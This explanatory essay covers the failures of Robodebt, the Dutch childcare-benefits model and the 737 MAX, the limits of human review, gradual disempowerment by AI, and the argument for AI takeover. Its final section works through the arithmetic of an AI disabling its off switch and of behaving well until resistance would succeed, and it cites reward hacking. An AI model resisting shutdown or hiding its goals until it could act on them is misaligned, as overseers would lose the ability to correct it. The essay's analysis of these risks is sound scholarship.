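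The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

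The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The royal commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

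The government stopped relying on income averaging alone because two recipients took it to the Federal Court. It avoided a ruling in one case by recalculating the debt to zero. In September 2019, its own Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. That November, the government settled the other case and ended the practice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

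The Dutch tax office pays benefits that cover part of parents' childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims to investigate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The model gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they saw only the score and not the reasons for it.

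NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the tax office could treat parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs. They lost their benefits without learning why, and the tax office could also demand back everything it had paid them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a parent received €9,000 towards a €10,000 childcare bill but could prove that she had paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate correction might cost her a few hundred euros, but the tax office would demand the full €9,000.

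The risk model only influenced whom officials investigated. People decided that a family should lose everything over a small mistake.

Politicians, officials and judges all had chances to stop this. In *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives blamed parliament for passing poor laws and failing to fix them, and the agencies for acting unlawfully. It said the administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and ignored them. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

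The committee partly blamed a harsh political climate in which MPs and journalists pushed for a tough policy on fraud. It also blamed the requirement that agencies justify their enforcement work with business cases that counted the benefits they recovered, which gave them a financial reason to look for more fraud even where there was none.

Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some of these families had other problems as well, so the second figure doesn't show how many children would have stayed at home if the tax office had acted lawfully. The number of parents compensated is also an unreliable count of victims. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them were not victims,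 according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

In 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, began to consider whether repayments were proportionate. Mark Rutte's government fell over the scandal in January 2021, as the scale of the failings became clear (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the failings serious and systemic but said that the rule of law had eventually worked. A parent whom the tax office accused in 2012 had to wait at least seven years for it to work.

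### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these could make the nose rise too far in some conditions. It delegated the correction to software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had also delegated much of its checking of new aircraft to Boeing employees.

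MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances less than five months later.

Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, but they left important details out of the maintenance log. The pilots of flight 610 had to work out the problem while alarms went off, and Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew overrode the software by cutting the power, but then could not move the tail by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying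 too fast.

Boeing and the FAA had more time to act than the pilots did. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

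Congressional investigators named production pressure as one of the main causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training. Drawing attention to powerful new software would have put that promise at risk.

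The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died while searching for the Lion Air victims. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) argues that this reflects badly on the rules, since an aircraft that complied with them crashed twice. Democratic staff wrote the report, but this point is hard to dispute.

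Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. Engineers then changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once per event and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

### How the errors survived

In each case, people treated an output as a fact when it was only a reason to investigate. Before Robodebt, an officer opened a file when two records didn't match, but under Robodebt the mismatch could lead directly to a debt. Dutch officials treated paperwork errors as proof of fraud, and Boeing's engineers let the system move the plane's tail based on one sensor's reading without comparing it with the other sensor's.

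The people affected then had to show that the output was wrong, usually with less information than those who had set up the system. The Australian student needed five-year-old payslips, and the Dutch parent had to answer an accusation that nobody had explained to her. The comparison is looser for the pilots, who did not have to prove anything to an official, but they had only seconds to diagnose a fault that Boeing had had years to identify.

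Shifting the burden of proof let the Australian government pursue far more people. At its peak, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year. The department no longer had to check each case before raising a debt, so many errors came to light only if the recipient objected. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. People who are ill, have moved house or struggle with online forms are less likely to object, so the wrong debts that went uncorrected probably fell most heavily on those least able to pay.

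Responsibility was also spread across several organisations. In Australia, one department ran the scheme, another was responsible for the policy, the tax office supplied the data and private debt collectors pursued the money. Each could assume that someone else had checked whether the scheme was legal. Ministers later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful, although officials had withheld information from him. Boeing could likewise point to the FAA's approval, which rested partly on work by Boeing's own employees.

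In all three cases, someone wrote down a serious warning, but the warnings often got no further than a manager who had a reason not to pass them on. Better reporting would not have been enough. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew in 2017 that Robodebt was issuing inaccurate debt notices, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

Automation bias therefore explains only part of what happened. The Australian government's desire to save A$1.7 billion through Robodebt didn't depend on trusting a computer. People made the decisive choices, and the technology was often very simple. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and MCAS followed fixed rules about when to move the tail. Only the Dutch model learned from data, and it did not set the repayment rule that ruined families. More advanced AI could not have fixed Robodebt's method either,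 because a yearly total doesn't contain the fortnightly earnings that the law required.

### The right to human review

The best-known legal remedy is a right to have a person involved in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent or authorised by law. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

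The word "solely" leaves a gap. If software produces a score and an employee signs the refusal, the organisation can say that a person decided. The Dutch court that ruled for Uber's drivers dealt with this by examining what the company's reviewers had actually done.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The case concerned a person who was refused a loan after the bank received a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Without this rule, the applicant could go to the bank, which might not be able to explain the score, or to SCHUFA, which could say that it had decided nothing. The judgment makes it harder for two organisations to avoid responsibility by dividing a decision between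 them.

The judgment might also help people in the Dutch parents' position, since officials there worked from a score they could not explain. This is less certain, because the score influenced which parents officials investigated, and officials still had to decide what each parent owed.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

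These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 would probably have covered only the Dutch risk model. The Act leaves most aircraft safety to aviation law. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which describes Robodebt's averaging quite well. A government could therefore repeat Robodebt without breaching Article 14, although in Europe it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

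### Can people do the reviewing?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend it. He found that most of them depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they cannot do, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. A review that doesn't work can still make a bad system look acceptable. An agency might buy software that nobody would let run unsupervised, add a reviewer and claim to have solved the problem. If harm follows, it can blame the reviewer. (After the 737 MAX crashes, some people blamed the pilots, and the House report has a chapter section titled "The Pilot Response Blame Game".)

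Green wants to move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan.

A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports his doubts about reviewers. Gaudeul and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Participants followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

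Defenders of human review reply that such failures show what reviewers need. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job and the right intentions. The professionals in the 2025 experiment could change the outcome, but a person who looks at one application at a time can hardly notice that a system treats women worse on average. An auditor can detect this by comparing a thousand decisions. This suggests that reviewers should check the facts of individual cases and auditors should look for patterns of discrimination.

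Some recent evidence suggests that access to information helps. The dermatology doctors who used CORA usually resisted its wrong advice when they judged that none of its sources supported that advice, though the study did not test whether showing the sources caused this. European law is also starting to give people who contest a decision a right to more information. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

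Australia's old procedure also suggests that a person can usefully review an automated match. Officers had time to read the file and the legal power to get pay records from employers, so they could check the match against independent evidence. The procedure was slow, and nobody seems to have measured how often the officers were wrong. Robodebt's main attraction was its speed, but it was faster because it removed the step in which officers found out whether a debt existed.

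Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to, since he would accept human review if an agency could show that it worked. A harder problem for his proposal is that institutions can fail in the same way as individual reviewers. The Ombudsman relied on what officials told him, and the FAA relied on Boeing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, giving a public body the power to audit such systems, and placing officials under a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. That duty may matter most, because auditors who see only what the agency chooses to show them, like clerks who see only a score, lack the information to check a decision properly.

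### Taking the task back

The three cases show that delegating decisions to software can endanger the public, even when the software is simple and works as designed. In each case, people could still take the task back. The government ended Robodebt's averaging with an announcement. MCAS overpowered two crews in flight, but engineers could still rewrite the software. Dutch judges could decide for themselves to change how they interpreted the law.

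Most of the delay came from people who had reasons to carry on. The courts, inquiries and engineers who ended the harm acted after much of it was irreversible. They dealt with particular systems, which is easier than changing the incentives that produced those systems. The Dutch committee warned in 2024 that the patterns behind the benefits scandal were still in place and that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow".

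## How delegation could become dependence that cannot be undone

The Australian government could end Robodebt's income averaging with an announcement because it could still pay benefits without the averaging. Organisations can gradually lose this option if they stop training people to do a task and build other services on top of the software that now does it. They would still have the right to take the task back, but they could not use it without severely disrupting the services that depend on the software.

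Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could reach this position with AI, even if no AI system ever rebels. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions they live under, and might even die out. This claim goes far beyond the findings of the Robodebt and 737 MAX inquiries, and it depends on several premises that could be false.

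### Why institutions have needed people

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these institutions cannot run without people.

A person can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. None of these people has to care about her. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people.

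Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one who needs an army has a reason not to enrage soldiers' families. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep some people on his side. Culture depends on people too, because beliefs spread through them, and when a belief ruins the community holding it, the belief tends to disappear with the community. This limits harm only loosely, as centuries of witch trials show.

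AI could remove the need for people in all of these roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. A calculator does the sums, but somebody has to know which sums to do. An AI system that could do both would leave people with fewer jobs to move into. The argument therefore holds only if AI can replace people almost everywhere, including in government offices and armies. If AI only makes people more productive, employers and governments will still need them.

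If AI did replace most workers, people would no longer get most of their money from wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or state payments, but a growing share of the economy has nothing to do with them. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a family spends 40% of its income on food and heating. If its income doubles but food and heating become six times as expensive, the family can no longer afford the same amount, which would cost 120% of its new income.

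A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would also have less to lose by ignoring its citizens, especially if machines did most of the policing. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

In culture, an idea could spread among AI systems without helping people or even needing them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that emerged in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. People could then get similar behaviour from another company's model with a few lines of prompting. But this is weak evidence that ideas can spread without people, since people spread Sydney, probably because they found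 it entertaining.

The best evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes from countries that rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite these countries, which political scientists call rentier states, as cases where governments became more independent of their citizens because they didn't have to tax them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its citizens. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its government still taxes citizens and needs them as teachers, police officers and soldiers.

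### Why one institution may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if companies stopped needing workers, taxing the companies and sharing out the money would move the problem without solving it. Citizens would live on payments from a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their profits to influence government policy, as tobacco companies did for decades. And if the government regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what people hear about it.

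People can depend on the state and still have political power. Pensioners in rich democracies often live largely on state payments, and politicians compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners share a country with workers whom the government does need, and that human officials count the votes. Every government so far has needed at least part of its population. Kulveit and colleagues use this to explain why people overlook the danger, but it also means nobody has seen their central premise tested.

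### Two firms and a human reviewer

People might also hand over control without wanting to, because each fears falling behind. Suppose two competing lenders use AI to decide on loans, and each can either pay people to review the decisions or drop the review. The table gives their yearly earnings in millions, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
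| **Firm A drops review** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If firm B keeps its reviewers, firm A earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If firm B drops its reviewers, firm A earns 7 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping them. Firm A therefore drops review whatever it expects firm B to do, and so does firm B. In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm ends up with 7, although each would earn 10 if both kept their reviewers.

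A law that made both firms keep their reviewers would bring them back to 10 each. The fine for breaking it would have to be more than 4, the most a firm can gain by being the only one to cheat. If inspectors caught only one violation in five, the fine would have to be more than 20.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure in most industries and think other incentives would add to it. An employer has to pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes for a worker but not for an AI system. Students and employers also have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to replace, so fewer skilled people will be available even if AI turns out worse than expected.

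The game leaves out everyone except the two firms, and its table doesn't show why they earn less when both drop review. They may be passing the savings on to borrowers, in which case a law that restores their profits works like a price-fixing cartel. Or unreviewed mistakes may be costing them money, in which case borrowers probably want the law too. The game also assumes that review is worth having, but reviewers sometimes spoil more correct decisions than they fix.

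Real firms also compete year after year. A firm that drops review gains 4 in the first year but loses 3 in every later year once its rival drops review too. Two patient firms might therefore both keep their reviewers without any law. This is much harder with hundreds of firms, or with a foreign competitor that the law doesn't reach.

The game's most important omission here is the cost of bringing review back. A real lender would have to find and train new reviewers, and this expense is what makes firms dependent after competition has led them to give up control. If it cost each firm 30, a firm would need ten years to recover the money, because going back would raise its earnings from 7 to 10 a year. A chief executive who expects to leave in four years would have little reason to start. The cost also rises as experienced reviewers retire.

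### When switching off costs too much

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this process the "erosion of control". In their account, AI systems begin by handling emails and office administration and go on to run departments and supply chains. People then need more AI to keep up with AI-run businesses, and they lose the skills they would need to take over again. Each step saves time or money, so authority passes to AI without anyone deciding to surrender it.

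Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to our reliance on the power grid, which people couldn't shut down without immense harm. Their argument has a gap, though, because rich countries depend completely on electricity and people still control the grid. Engineers understand it and can replace one part while the rest keeps running. So depending on a system means losing control of it only if people can't correct it while it runs.

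Regulators could ground the 737 MAX for 20 months while engineers rewrote its software, because airlines had other aircraft to fly. If every airliner in the world had used the same software, regulators would have had to choose between stopping air travel and letting a dangerous system fly, though engineers would still have understood the fault. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a future in which people have no alternative to the automated systems they depend on and no longer understand them well enough to fix them.

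Armed forces may find it hardest to stop relying on AI, because a country that removed it from its defences could become weaker than its rivals. No regulator can impose a rule on rival countries, so their governments would need a treaty that each could verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, include gradual disempowerment among the dangers that such treaties might address. They also explain why verification would be difficult. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons it gave off, but nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI system will do.

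### Advice that people follow without understanding it

Altman described a more personal version of this process in 2025 in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the first episode of MD MEETS, a podcast by Mathias Döpfner, who heads the publisher Axel Springer. According to the Odesa news site Slovo, Altman said that humanity could lose control of AI entirely by accident. He asked listeners to imagine an AI model whose advice they almost always follow. As it becomes more intelligent, it starts giving advice that they don't understand but that turns out to be right. They can follow it or lose to people who do. Eventually everyone who wants to stay competitive does what the model recommends, and the model improves further by learning from the results. Altman asked who would then be in control.

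Altman had raised the same worry in July 2025 at a Federal Reserve event, where he said that "society can just veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone meaning harm, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In October he gave a different explanation to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that AI models might "accidentally take over the world" because so many people talk to the same one, which could subtly convince them of something without intending to. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people quite hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

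Cowen's answer works only against the version about persuasion. In the version Altman gave Döpfner, people follow the model's advice because they see that it works and that their competitors are using it, so the model doesn't have to change anyone's mind. Even an investor who dislikes the model could follow its advice for those reasons.

But following good advice isn't in itself a loss of control. Most patients take medicines whose chemistry they don't understand. They still decide that they want to get better, and other people test the medicines. Altman's investor can also still set her own goal, at least at first. But she can't see why the advice is good, so she can't tell if it starts to serve someone else's goal. She is much safer if somebody independent can test the advice, or if competing models give different advice.

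Altman also helps create the pressure he describes. He told Cowen that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and that an AI would clearly one day do the job much better than he does. He expected AI to run most of a significant OpenAI division within a few years. This is somewhat at odds with his later demand that there be no "handoff to AI", although a board that could dismiss an AI chief executive would keep some control. He also thought that people's greater trust in other people would slow such changes.

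In November 2026, the Oxford biologist Tim Coulson claimed that AI could domesticate people. Matt Jones had explored the same idea in a February lecture, *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026). He described his two dogs, which have food, healthcare and playtime and do no work, but whose ancestors were wolves that hunted and took risks. Altman made the same point about the Labrador, but the comparison with dogs is misleading about the cause. People domesticated dogs by controlling which ones bred over many generations, and nothing in Altman's scenario resembles that. People could lose the skills they need for independence much faster, within a single working life.

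### Slow decline or sudden collapse

A gradual process can still end abruptly, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like", which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He also argued that machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", which often differs from what they want. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. A powerful system that had to lower the number of reports might make crimes harder to report, and the figures would improve while the city became more dangerous.

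Christiano also warned that training can produce patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. Such patterns could come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly. His two worries need different remedies, because a city can fix a bad target by choosing a better measure, but a better measure won't remove a system that has learned to protect its own position.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario of "accumulative" risk, in which many moderate harms pile up, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. A country that could probably recover from a cyberattack on its banks in a normal year might not recover if the attack came during mass unemployment, when half the population believed that the government had faked the news reports about the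 attack.

Kasirzadeh's argument requires less of AI than Kulveit and colleagues' does, because AI systems could weaken a society in this way without replacing its workers or soldiers. It could therefore happen sooner. But each harm is visible and familiar, so governments have a better chance of reducing them one at a time.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In his August 2026 paper, he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers. He says every feedback loop in their scenarios makes matters worse, while real societies also push back.

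Jedlička expects people to act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and a movement of people who have lost jobs or independence to AI.

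He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Early decisions can last a long time, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. People will also differ in how they respond to AI in their private lives. In one study he cites, children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak. But psychologists have found that people often try to win back freedom they feel someone is taking away.

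Jedlička concludes that the expectation of very powerful AI could transform society before the technology exists, which he calls a "social singularity". A prediction that people will lose control might lead them to prevent that loss. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before people revolt. He doesn't claim to know how such a conflict would end, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the system it was directed against.

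His critique is a convincing argument that the process would not be smooth, but a less convincing one that people would stop it. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as he acknowledges, and Britain kept its power looms. His point about early decisions also supports Kulveit and colleagues, who fear choices that are hard to reverse.

Their 2025 paper also considers resistance, asking whether people would notice the process and stop it. It proposes limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and social norms that favour human influence. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them. Countries that held back could also fall behind those that did not. They think a government with advanced surveillance might be able to predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

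Timing therefore matters, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the workers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, workers would be most content when they had the most power, and would become angry after losing it. Jedlička's best reply is that people can act on what they expect. For example, American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on AI before it had replaced many of them.

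Governments have started to limit this delegation, California with a law on automated dismissal and the EU with a directive on platform work. Each applies to all competing firms in its territory, which is the remedy that follows from the game. But the directive and the AI Act's rules on human oversight are behind schedule, and it is not yet clear whether the laws will keep up with the technology.

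Voters who dislike the results can elect someone else, as long as governments follow the law and human officials carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues think that elections could continue but stop mattering, because politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them what was possible. That would take far more delegation than any government has attempted. Voters would have many chances to object before then, though, judging by the game, voters in one country might hesitate to act alone.

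Owners seem to be in an even better position, since a company's shareholders can replace its managers, whether these are people or machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical reason not to rely on this. English aristocrats owned most of the land at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They lost it to other people, though, and for humanity as a whole to lose power this way, AI systems would have to control property that no person could reclaim, legally or in practice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some systems may effectively own themselves, but they don't show how courts would come to allow it. If owners do stay in charge, most people could still lose their influence to a small group of shareholders.

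### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to measure the process well. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major business decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how much of the most popular content still comes from people. For politics, they could study how complicated laws have become and how much officials use AI to write them.

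Most of these figures could mislead. Workers' share of income would also fall if shareholders took a larger share. Legislators wrote complicated laws long before they had AI. And a company may record that a manager made a decision when she only approved what the software recommended. Kulveit and colleagues list how AI that helps people differs from AI that displaces their influence as an open question.

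Measuring how hard it is to go back would be more informative. A hospital or tax office could operate without its AI system for one day each year and record how much work it completed and how many mistakes it made, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run their plants by hand. If a hospital could read 90% of its usual number of scans on such a day in 2027 but only 30% in 2032, it would have become dependent, even if its patients were doing better than ever. The Polish colonoscopy study made a small comparison of this kind.

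A test like this could also count against the theory. If organisations use much more AI but can still manage without it, or if governments regularly reverse large delegations at a reasonable cost, then delegation is growing without becoming irreversible. A falling score would be harder to interpret, because a hospital that can't work without AI may be no worse off than one that can't work without electricity, as long as somebody still knows how to repair the AI.

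## How a superintelligent system could escape human control

Many people who want oversight of superintelligence worry about an AI system that would resist any attempt to repair it. In this takeover scenario, unlike in gradual disempowerment, the system pursues a goal nobody intended and acts to prevent people from stopping it.

The argument that a superintelligent system could escape human control has five steps. First, developers build AI systems that plan towards goals. Second, training gives some of these systems goals that differ from the intended ones. Third, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains money, computers and access. Fourth, some system becomes capable enough to get these things even if people try to stop it. Fifth, people can't regain control.

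Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares losing control of an AI system with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up even though it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system with the wrong goal would be trying to defeat efforts to contain it.

Carlsmith is more doubtful about a popular shortcut to the same conclusion: humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control ours. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the systems they build. The case for that conclusion therefore has to be made step by step.

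### Goals that nobody chose

In 1960, Wiener advised people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Developers today find this hard to do because they don't write down most of the purpose. Instead, they reward a system for doing well on something they can measure, and they only partly understand why the resulting system does well on it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case, from about a decade ago, of what researchers call reward hacking. A program learning to play a boat-racing game got rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

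A more intelligent program might realise that the point of a race is to finish it and still carry on circling. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that a system of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Carlsmith illustrates it with a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, even if it learned that most players want to win.

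The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and certain goals could still tend to go together in practice. Developers also select against bad behaviour wherever they can see it. The thesis therefore means we can't assume that a very intelligent system would automatically be good, but it doesn't show that training usually goes wrong.

### The arithmetic of an off switch

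In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to protect itself from harm, protect its goals from modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom later defended a similar idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, which LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises as the view that a few subgoals help with almost every final goal.

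A small calculation shows how this works for self-protection. Suppose achieving a goal is worth 100 to a system, and the system gets nothing if people switch it off first. If it leaves the off switch alone, there is a 20% chance that people will use it. Disabling the switch reduces the system's total by 5.

Allow: 0.8 × 100 = 80

Resist: 100 − 5 = 95

A system that only maximises a score for achieving its goal will resist being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. This applies even if the goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, since, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

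The system gains by resisting shutdown as long as its loss from resisting is less than 20, which is the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the goal. People could remove this incentive by raising that loss above 20. They could also promise to use the off switch less than 5% of the time, but this would defeat much of its purpose.

The calculation assumes that resistance always works. Suppose instead that the system has probability q of getting away with tampering, and that people switch it off whenever they catch it. Resisting is now worth 100q − 5, which is more than 80 only if q is above 85%. A system with a 50% chance of success would do better to leave the switch alone.

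This is reassuring about weak systems, but it limits what we can learn from them. The same system, with the same goal, would leave the switch alone while q was 50% and disable it once q reached 90%. From its earlier good behaviour, we would have learned about its abilities but very little about its goal. Carlsmith similarly argues that systems already in use might behave well for a long time because seizing power was not yet worth the risk. They would have to know a good deal about their own situation to do this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as plainer claims, lists as a precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training.

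### A system that is unsure what people want

The result changes if the system aims to give people what they want but isn't certain what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

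Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action would benefit the human by 100 units and a 20% chance that it would harm her by the same amount. The human knows which is true.

Go ahead: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

Switch itself off: 0

Wait: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

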